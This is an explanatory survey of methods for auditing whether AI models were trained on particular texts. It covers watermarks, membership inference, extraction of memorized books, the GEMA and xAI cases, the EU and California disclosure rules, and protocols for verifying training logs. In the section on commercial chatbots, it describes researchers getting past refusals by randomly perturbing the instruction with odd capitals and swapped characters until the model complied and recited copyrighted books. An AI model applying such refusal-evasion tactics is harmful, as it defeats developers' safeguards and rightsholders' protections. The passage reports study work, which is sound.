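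Ertan and colleagues prefer the broader claim because copyright protects an author's expression, not only exact copies. But it does not protect facts, so it treats a scene-by-scene rewrite of a novel differently from a summary of the facts in a news report. The developer must also have had a copy of the original to paraphrase it, which may matter to a court regardless of what the model learned. Anyone stating the null hypothesis should therefore specify whether a paraphrase counts as use.

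The researchers also argue that the models still learned the content. Using language models as judges, they found that answers from the models trained on ordinary paraphrases scored 52.8 on average, against 49.5 for those trained on the originals. But LLaMA without any fine-tuning scored only two or three points below 49.5, so the scores are weak evidence of what it learned from fine-tuning. They do suggest that a developer can train on paraphrases with little loss of quality, and a developer might rewrite web text just to clean it up, without intending to hide anything.

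Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests are insufficient on their own for copyright auditing. Their experiment supports this most clearly for negative results, because paraphrasing made members look more like non-members. If the tester can set the threshold correctly, paraphrasing does not make a false accusation more likely for a developer who used neither the work nor a paraphrase of it. Finding the correct threshold, the problem Zhang and colleagues raised, is still the accuser's harder problem.

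Owners who mark their documents in advance can choose a mark that depends on wording or one that depends on meaning. Random strings, lookalike letters and watermarked rewrites all depend on exact tokens, and a paraphrase replaces most of those. Rastogi and colleagues' test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published wording than to private versions, and a model trained on a new paraphrase is unlikely to do so.

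An invented fact such as Heritage Pie should survive any paraphrase that keeps the details, though not a rewrite that drops names and ingredients. But a mark in the meaning like this shows only that the content reached the model, perhaps through somebody else's summary, whereas a mark in the wording shows that the published text or a quotation from it did.

### When training continues

Later training can partly overwrite what a model learned from a document. Banaei and colleagues tracked this by saving their version of OLMo 2 1B every 1,000 updates and comparing each copy with the official model at the same point. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the training stage's roughly 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, some 40 billion tokens later. The true share is probably lower, because the first saved copy came an average of 495 updates after the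 insertion, when the effect may already have started to fade.

Timing nevertheless made little difference to the final result in this experiment. The developer's recipe steadily reduces the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, to zero. Early documents therefore changed the model more than late ones did, but their effect had longer to fade. Repetition mattered much more. For papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The researchers needed somewhere between four and eight copies to detect most individual papers at a false positive rate of 1%.

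Teaching the model to follow instructions weakened the membership signal much less. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the developer's full post-training recipe of fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and two rounds of reinforcement learning. The average effect of membership fell to 89% of its original size. The test's advantage over guessing fell to 74%, which lowers the AUC from 0.77 to about 0.70. A tester who pools documents would need about twice as many to make up the difference.

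Post-training probably weakens the trace less because it involves much less text, most of it unlike the documents in question. The 89% figure measures how much of the trace remains, but an outsider may find it harder to detect than the researchers did. The researchers gave their comparison model the same post-training, so its other effects cancelled out. An outsider who compares a finished chatbot with an ordinary base model has to separate a document's trace from everything else that post-training changed.

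Inherited watermark signals also fade gradually with further training. Sander and colleagues (2024) took a model whose fine-tuning data was 10% watermarked and fine-tuned it again on text written by people. The typical p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, but p-values change much faster than the signal behind them. The corresponding $z$-score fell from about 7.9 to 5.6, so roughly 70% of the signal remained. Scoring twice as many predictions would restore the original p-value, if the tester has enough fresh text.

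A data watermark held up about as well in *Leave No TRACE*, which took a model fine-tuned on one of its watermarked datasets and trained it further on 2.94 million unmarked samples. The p-value rose from $2.2 \times 10^{-94}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{-36}$, so $z$ fell from about 20.6 to 12.5, or to 61% of its former value. The signal was so strong that this loss made no practical difference. But if $z$ had started at 3, the same proportional loss would have reduced it to 1.8 and raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.04.

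Both watermark experiments used a model trained for three passes over the marked text, and each followed a single sequence of training. Their results are reasonable evidence about a company that fine-tunes on somebody's data and then continues fine-tuning, but poor evidence about an archive that a frontier model was trained on once, early in pretraining. The closest result to that case is the 21% from OLMo, which comes from a late stage of training.

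Marks that depend on meaning may last longer, since later text can mention or build on a fact without repeating its wording. That advantage does not apply to Heritage Pie, because nobody else writes about an invented dish. Cui and colleagues' model still usually gave the right details after further training on trivia questions, but that training was short compared with what a commercial model goes through.

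### When the trainer can filter the marked data

In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model without handing over their data. Each one, called a client, trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. A hospital that took part might want proof that its data influenced the final model. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) tested whether a watermark in the client's text could provide that proof.

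In a simulation with 30 clients, two used text with a green-list watermark. When the server simply averaged the clients' changes, the watermark was clearly detectable in the shared model, with a p-value of $5 \times 10^{-24}$ for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters trained on instructions. When the server instead screened out changes that looked unusual, the p-value was 0.28. Even with nine clients using watermarked text, screening raised the p-value for a smaller model from $3 \times 10^{-14}$ to 0.73. The shared model's loss rose by at most 0.34%.

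A stronger watermark leaves a clearer trace but also makes the client's changes stand out more. In one set of experiments, 60% of the watermarking clients got past the screening when the bonus for green tokens was zero, which leaves no trace to detect, and 0.7% did with a bonus of 5. A second watermark, which does not alter the model's probabilities, was undetectable in the shared model even without screening. Huang and colleagues found no setting in which a watermark both left a detectable trace and got past the screening.

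These models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the result depends on a server that receives each client's contribution separately. A developer who trains on a single mixed dataset doesn't see contributions separately. Screening of this kind is also a standard defense against faulty or malicious clients, so a server might remove a watermark without anyone intending it.

### When other people run the weights

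The output watermarks of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT are added by the software that picks each token, and the model's weights contain no trace of them. This works as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs it with their own software, which picks tokens with ordinary random numbers unless they choose to add a watermark. The developer's key then can't be used to identify the text, even if nobody has changed the weights.

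A developer who wants a lasting watermark in an open model has to build it into the weights. One way is to train the model on another model's watermarked text until it produces the pattern by itself, deliberately using the inheritance seen in the distillation experiments. This takes a lot of data and computing power. A second method needs less of both. It adds a fixed random preference for certain tokens to the model's last layer, but outsiders can work out the preference more easily because it never changes with context. A third, GaussMark, adds random noise to some of the weights.

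Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. If $h$ is that state and $U$ the original layer, the new scores are

$$(U + \Delta W)\,h,$$

where the added part, $\Delta W$, does three things in succession. It maps the state to a position that reflects the meaning of the text so far, uses that position to select from a limited number of green lists, and gives tokens on the selected list a bonus. Sentences with similar meanings tend to select similar lists, so a paraphrase should keep more of the watermark than it would if the lists depended on exact words.

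To test a text, the developer compares the marked model with the unmarked original, using the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}.$$

A token with a probability of 0.30 under the marked model and 0.25 under the original adds 0.18 to the sum. Bakshi and colleagues report that this test detects at least 99% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. In one comparison, GaussMark detected 64% on one model and 40% on another. They also found that OpenStamp was harder to remove by paraphrasing or fine-tuning than earlier watermarks embedded in model weights.

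The method has a serious weakness as court evidence, which Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge. The score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so there is no single null distribution and the test gives no generally valid p-value. The developer must instead estimate the false positive rate from comparable texts, which is as hard here as it is for the publisher of an archive. The developer must also keep the original layer secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other. The method therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are public.

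How long such watermarks last depends on how people modify the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, had little effect on detection. This is expected, because quantization aims to preserve the model's behavior. The paper also tested merging, which combines the weights of two or more models without further training. Watermarks that edit the weights directly survived merging better than those that a model learns through training. Overall, though, the watermarks were not durable under common modifications, including fine-tuning.

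*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) proposes simulating merging while training the watermark, so that the model learns a pattern that survives merging. This addresses one modification at a time, and the developer cannot know in advance which modifications a downloader will make or in what order. Bakshi and colleagues' results suggest progress on fine-tuning, but the absence of a watermark is not evidence that a text came from another model.

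Fine-tuning by others is less of a problem for evidence about training data. In OLMo, an open-weight model, traces of individual documents largely survived post-training. But it is hard to tell which developer trained on the documents. If a company has built its product on an open model, the auditor should test the open model too. If that test is also positive, the open model's developer may be responsible, and only a clearly stronger signal in the product would point to the company.

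The table sets the tests against the four changes. "Calculated" marks figures that follow from the arithmetic above and not from an experiment.

| Test | Generated text paraphrased | Documents paraphrased before training | Model trained further | Open weights fine-tuned by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output watermark added at sampling | SynthID-Text detection fell from 99.9% to 35.1% in one study; other results range from almost 0% to 57% | Does not apply | Developer can keep adding it | Lost unless the new operator adds one |
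| Watermark in the weights | OpenStamp better than earlier methods; effect size not covered here | Does not apply | Not covered here | Little loss from quantization; poor durability overall |
| Inherited watermark signal | Does not apply | Not covered here | About 70% of $z$ left after a second fine-tuning | Same experiment, on an open-weight model |
| Membership inference | Does not apply | Average AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.58 with LoRA; 0.7 to 0.8 left with full fine-tuning | At most 21% of an early document's peak effect left after later mid-training; 89% of the average effect left after post-training | Same post-training result, on an open-weight model |
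| Dataset inference | Does not apply | Not covered here; about five times as many documents needed (calculated) | Not covered here; about twice as many needed after post-training (calculated) | As for further training |
| Data watermark in the wording | Does not apply | Not covered here; probably mostly lost | 61% of $z$ left after 2.94 million unmarked samples | Same experiment, on an open-weight model |
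| Data watermark in the meaning | Does not apply | Not covered here; should survive if the details do | Right details 76.5% of the time after training on trivia | Same experiment, on an open-weight model |

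## Recovering training text from a model's outputs

A model sometimes writes out a long passage of a book almost word for word. This gives the book's owner stronger evidence than a membership score can, without a held-out set or a mark placed in advance. Researchers call recovering text this way extraction. It is possible only if the model has memorized the passage, meaning that its weights store the text in some form.

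### Why a long passage is strong evidence

Extraction depends on the same log-probabilities as the loss. If a model has an average loss of $L$ on a passage of $n$ tokens, the probability that it writes the passage exactly, given the text before it, is

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = e^{-nL}.$$

Even at a loss of 2.0, as in the earlier football results example, the probability of writing a given 50 tokens is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. To have one chance in a thousand, the model needs an average loss of 0.14, or a probability of about 87% for each correct token. Distinctive prose is almost never that predictable for 50 tokens in a row unless the model has learned the passage itself, but a standard software license or a list of numbers may be.

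Short passages are much weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.5% of cases. For 5,000 passages from entries newer than the training data, the rate was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be good guesses. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and on only one of the newer ones, which turned out to have been in the training data. Fifty tokens, or about 37 words, is the usual minimum in this research.

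The prompt also must not give the passage away, because a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it has seen the sentence before. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) finds a subtler version of this problem in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Each prompt included a detailed summary of the excerpt, about half its length. The researchers collected 100 replies per excerpt and counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance, and the replies came to about 100 times the length of the book, which left many opportunities for such matches.

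The paper also reports unbroken stretches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. But its researchers didn't try the method on books the models could not have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorization. Cooper published the criticism because people involved in current or planned lawsuits wanted to cite the figure.

### Books in open-weight models

With log-probability access, a tester can calculate the probability of a passage without generating it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They took the first 100 tokens of each book, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability of the next 50. They then repeated this every 10 characters to the end of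 the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

The table gives the share of each book that lies within at least one passage above a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

| Book | Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
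| | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| | Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Pythia 12B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels, but extraction clearly shows this only for the two Llama models and only for *Harry Potter*. Results for most of the 200 books were closer to those for *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of Books3 passages.

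For comparison, Cooper and colleagues ran the same calculation on four books published after the Llama models were trained. In one of them, no passage had a probability above $10^{-15}$, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. That means an average token probability of at most about 50%, compared with the 87% needed to count as extracted. The gap is wide enough that the comparison books don't have to be perfectly matched, as they would in dataset inference.

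They also had Llama 3.1 70B write out *Harry Potter*, starting from only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used a search method that keeps the likeliest continuations, and supplied a heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Frontier developers withhold log-probabilities and train their chatbots not to recite copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered long passages from four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the models' replies. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it refused, they tried random variations of the instruction, with changes such as odd capitals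 and swapped characters, until one worked. They then kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

They counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share recovered | Longest stretch | Variations tried | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
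| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. The researchers tried thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. As expected, extraction failed at the first step for a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it.

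### Where the model found the text

A passage that a model reproduces may come from a copy other than the one in dispute. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete exactly from the first half. A model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete about 150,000. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages.

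Near-copies explained most of this. For every such passage that Liu and colleagues looked up in the original data, they found a slightly different version that the deletion had missed. When they deleted any text that had even five consecutive tokens in common with a passage, the share fell to about 1%. The remaining passages were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, also reports many licenses and other boilerplate among the passages that the model can complete.

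Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. Models fine-tuned on the garbled versions could complete the original, although the training data contained no long run of the original's tokens. A developer could train a model this way and then truthfully say that a search for the article in its data had found nothing.

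Whether these results undermine extraction depends on what counts as membership. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues count a near-copy as a member because the model was trained on its content, and by that definition most of the 40% are correct detections. The same passages could produce false positives if the null hypothesis is that the developer left out the publisher's own copy but kept the rest of the web, as in Zhang and colleagues' coin flip.

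Quotations cause the same problem. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could complete four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included lines that Coates quotes from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. An accuser should therefore choose passages that nobody else has quoted, and search the web for copies. A stretch of 9,070 words is hard to explain by quotation, but it could still come from a pirated copy on somebody else's website.

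### When nothing comes out

Failure to extract a text is poor evidence that the developer didn't use it, as *Sandman Slim* shows. How much text can be extracted also depends on the test. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds substantially more memorization when it counts passages with small differences as well as exact matches.

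A commercial chatbot may refuse to reproduce a text because of the developer's safeguards, not because the model hasn't memorized it. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and Ahmed and colleagues found that it sometimes refused a request and later granted an identical one.

Log-probabilities can reveal passages that would never appear in practice. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set the bar at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations. That was about $10^{-21}$, and passages covering 68.5% of the novel exceeded it. Producing a passage with that probability would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, a tester could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book. (One comparison book doesn't give a false positive rate, so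 the passages just above the bar are weak evidence. With a bar 100,000 times higher, the share was still 55.6%.)

A text that is hard to extract may still be detectable by other tests. Hayes and colleagues found that extraction and membership scores do not correlate, probably because they measure different things. If training on an unusual document lowers its per-token loss from 4.0 to 3.8, LiRA might detect the change, but the probability that the model generates 50 tokens of the document would still be about $3 \times 10^{-83}$.

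### Why resemblance is weaker

When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the right characters and a pale shape among the trees, but no passage matched the book's text for long enough to count as extraction. The model's training data clearly included information about the story, but that information could have come from summaries and fan sites.

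A study of image models suggests that resemblance often can't be traced to any one source. WebWire's *When AI art has no author* reported in August 2026 that Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT built image generators from many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. They switched off the components trained on a certain picture to see what a generator would have produced without it. For each generated image, they looked for the removal that changed it most.

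They built 24 of these generators, using between 256 and more than 160,000 training images. The largest change shrank as the number of images grew. In the larger generators, they could often remove any single image, or an artist's entire work, without changing the output. They found the same pattern on a small scale when they retrained 1,282 ordinary models instead of switching off components.

An artist who recognizes her style in a generated picture therefore can't assume that her work caused it. But the developer can't use this result to defend itself against a charge of copying her pictures into its training data, because every image that Dai and Gifford removed had been used in training. Their method also removes one image or one artist at a time, so if two artists paint alike, removing either may not change the picture, even though removing both would. And an average decline in influence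 doesn't rule out exceptions, as the recitations of *Harry Potter* show for text.

### Extraction in court

Extraction was central to a German case in which GEMA, a music rights society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine artists. The Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA on November 11, 2025. *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not dispute training on the lyrics, so the parties argued over whether its models had memorized them. The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's replies and, as PwC's *LG München* explains, ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex.

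Memorization mattered because the court accepted that a legal exception for text and data mining covered copying to prepare training data. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) notes that the exception did not extend to training the model itself. OpenAI argued that its models contain only statistical patterns and that users are responsible for what they prompt, but CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* reports that the court rejected both arguments. The court found it enough that simple prompts produced recognizable lyrics, even if the model held them only as probabilities spread across its parameters.

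OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). By then the same court had also ruled for GEMA against the AI music company Suno, but that judgment was not yet final. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court considered Suno's model a copy of the songs because people can get the originals out of it. Suno had admitted using at least one of the six songs during development. Neither case therefore shows how a court would treat extraction if the developer denied all use of a work and the claimant had no company records to contradict the denial.

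A British court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image model, in the Getty case. American courts have yet to decide whether a model can itself be a copy of what it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that they will find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the likeliest one under current law. (Lemley has represented AI developers in several of the cases that the article discusses.)

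On that view, the same measurements could prove training without proving that the model contains a copy. The 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* is evidence that Llama's developer trained on the novel's text. Only the 12.3% can practically be extracted, and even that can take up to 100,000 attempts per passage, which a judge might not call straightforward.

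## Checking a developer's disclosures and training records

An auditor with a developer's training records can look up a document instead of inferring its use from the model's behavior. But the developer wrote those records, so the auditor also has to check that they are complete and that they describe the released model's training. Laws in the EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and researchers have proposed ways to check the full records.

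### What developers must publish

Besides the duty to mark outputs, the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content. The summary requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. The form covers data from every stage of training, but not documents that a product only fetches while answering.

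The form asks for little detail. The provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It has to name a public dataset only if that dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data the provider used of the same kind, such as text or images. It lists the top 10% of domain names, by amount of content, from the websites it scraped itself. For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to say that it has such licenses and whether they cover text, images or other media.

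A newspaper may therefore be missing from the summary even if the provider trained on its whole archive. Its site may be too small for the top 10%, or the provider may have taken the articles from Common Crawl. The form treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so providers don't have to list the domains in it. They also don't have to disclose individual works. The European Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

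The form is more useful for detecting distillation. A provider that generated training data with another company's model must name that model if it is on the market. A developer that found its own watermark signal in a rival's model could check whether the rival's summary names the developer's model. The summary could correctly omit it if the signal came from watermarked text that the rival scraped from the web by accident, because this part of the form covers only data generated by the provider or on its behalf.

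The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check whether a provider filled in the form correctly but will not check whether the provider used specific content, so a publisher who doubts a summary has to find evidence elsewhere.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), developers must address 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and collection dates, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law does not expressly require a list of individual works. OpenAI's disclosure groups its training data into broad sources, such as public material,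 data from partners, information from users and synthetic data.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over its training data disclosure law. xAI argues that details of its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the law regulates only commercial speech and gives consumers facts that help them choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

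In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement of the law against xAI while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Popular AI reports that one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement temporarily, so the constitutional questions will stay open whichever side wins.

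### What lawsuits can uncover

A lawsuit can uncover records that no summary contains. In Bartz v. Anthropic, which depended on documents and the company's admissions, the court held that training on the authors' books did not violate copyright law, as Ertan and colleagues report. The judge did not extend that protection to pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a general library. A test of the model could not have settled the second point, because even a perfect membership test shows only that a model was trained on a book, not whether the developer bought its copy or what else it did with that copy.

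Claimants can also ask to search the training data itself. In the New York Times case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched it on computers OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, apparently by accident. Such an inspection depends on the developer producing the whole dataset.

### Why a plausible log is not enough

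A more demanding check would establish that training on the data the developer disclosed produced the released model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a protocol for this. The developer gives a trusted verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. The verifier then checks whether training each checkpoint on the data the developer claims to have used next would turn it into the following checkpoint.

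A false log can pass a simple version of this check, because different data can change a model in nearly the same way. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how a developer could use this to deny having trained on a certain picture. Each training step uses a small batch of examples. For every step that used the picture, the developer draws 200 batches without it and logs the one whose effect on the weights is closest to that of the real batch. A verifier who repeats the step with the logged batch gets almost the same weights as the developer did.

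Kong and colleagues could produce valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8% of the pictures in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in a set of small photographs. The models were tiny, with at most 5.75 million parameters. The method fails for unusual pictures, because no other batch has a similar effect. If the same is true of text, a developer would find it hardest to forge logs for unusual documents, which membership tests also detect best.

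A forged log also shows only that the developer could have trained without the picture. A court deciding what probably happened could weigh the log against download records or an engineer's testimony.

Choi and colleagues rule out this kind of forgery by making the order of training depend on the data. The developer hashes every document $d_1, \dots, d_a$, joins the hashes together with a random number $r$, and hashes the result:

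$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\circ$ means joining end to end. The result, $s$, determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training documents. If the developer later removes one article from the list, $s$ changes, which gives different starting weights and a completely different order. The saved checkpoints no longer match, and the developer can't choose convenient replacement batches because $s$ determines what goes into each one.

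Forgery may be harder than it looks even without this safeguard. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves for several mathematical models of training that very few possible data points would closely imitate a given one. It also cites work by Suliman and colleagues, who found that forged batches usually cause larger errors than ordinary variation in training does. A strict verifier might therefore notice them. But the verifier has to tolerate whatever differences arise when the hardware repeats a computation, so fixing the order in advance is the safer defense.

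### Which false accounts the protocol catches

Retraining every segment would cost as much as the original training. Choi and colleagues therefore start with a cheaper test, based on the fact that a model briefly remembers the data it has just seen. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, they compute

$$M(d, W) = L_{\text{held-out}}(W) - L(d, W),$$

where $L(d, W)$ is the loss on the document and $L_{\text{held-out}}(W)$ is the average loss on documents left out of training. If the log is true, $M$ should on average jump at the first checkpoint after the segment that contained the document, and then slowly decline. The random order also determines which documents the developer leaves out, so the verifier has the well-matched held-out set that outsiders lack.

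Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computing cost of the training run. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with 18 segments between checkpoints. The researchers tried several false accounts:

| False account | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| The developer joins the start of one training run to the end of another, which used undisclosed data | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the data claimed before it |
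| The developer hides the jump with made-up checkpoints in between | The made-up checkpoints show no fresh memory of the data claimed for them |
| The developer claims data that it left out | Too many of the claimed documents show no jump in $M$; the test picked up omissions as small as 5% of a segment |
| The developer adds undisclosed data to a segment | The memory test finds nothing, but retraining the segment gives different weights |

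The last case matters most to a publisher, and the protocol handles it worst. The verifier can't run the memory test without the text, and doesn't know what the developer added. Retraining exposed added GitHub code equal to 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. A newspaper's 1,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each would be about 0.2% of a segment, and the verifier could notice them only by retraining the right segment, if at all. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

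If the publisher supplies the articles, the verifier can at least run the memory test on them at every checkpoint. A jump in the results at one checkpoint would show roughly when the developer used them. The method would work best for a large collection.

The protocol also requires the developer to know the data before training begins, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. The verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and the developer must give the verifier its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a mutually trusted computing cluster with no outside connection. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a related task, proving that a developer did not use certain data, as unsolved.

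### Repeating training steps exactly

Small additions are hard to find partly because the same training step can produce slightly different weights each time, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Careful control of the software can remove this variation. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got bit-for-bit identical results. If a step can be repeated exactly, even one undisclosed article in it should produce a mismatch.

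The verifier still has to pick the right step. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the verifier repeats $s$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}.$$

If a verifier checks 10 of 200 training steps at random, the chance of checking at least one false step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. The developer has to seal the records before learning which steps the verifier will check.

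Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by checking more of the steps with unusual losses or unusually large weight changes. When the simulated cheating altered the learning rate, this cut audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on the setting. When the cheating skipped updates, it barely showed in the losses or weight changes, and in one setting the audit took 38% longer than with random checks. An added news article would probably not stand out either, since it resembles the rest of the data.

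*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update in a full training run and repeats a random 1% of them while training is under way. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At each update, the software stores a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights, so a developer can't quietly swap in a different model between two updates. For the largest model, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. The system detected added data far more reliably than the memory test of Choi and colleagues.

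A developer who wants to hide an archive could still concentrate it in a few updates. In the GPT-2 run, each update used about half a million tokens, so the newspaper's million tokens would fit into two or three. With 1% of updates checked, the chance of catching at least one of two false updates is about 2%. If the developer instead mixed the archive into the rest of the data, spreading it across 300 updates, the chance would be 95%.

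The stored hashes also let a verifier check whether a particular text was in the data, which addresses the unsolved problem from 2024. A negative answer means only that the exact text is absent, so a paraphrase could still be there. Another weakness of the practical version of the system is that part of the checking software runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. A court might want stronger assurance than this assumption if the developer has a lot at stake.

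### Proving training without revealing the data

Cryptography could remove the need to trust the developer's software or a verifier with access to the developer's secrets. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the developer first publishes commitments to its dataset and weights. A commitment hides its contents and prevents the developer from changing them afterwards. The developer then proves that running a stated training procedure on the committed data produces the committed weights.

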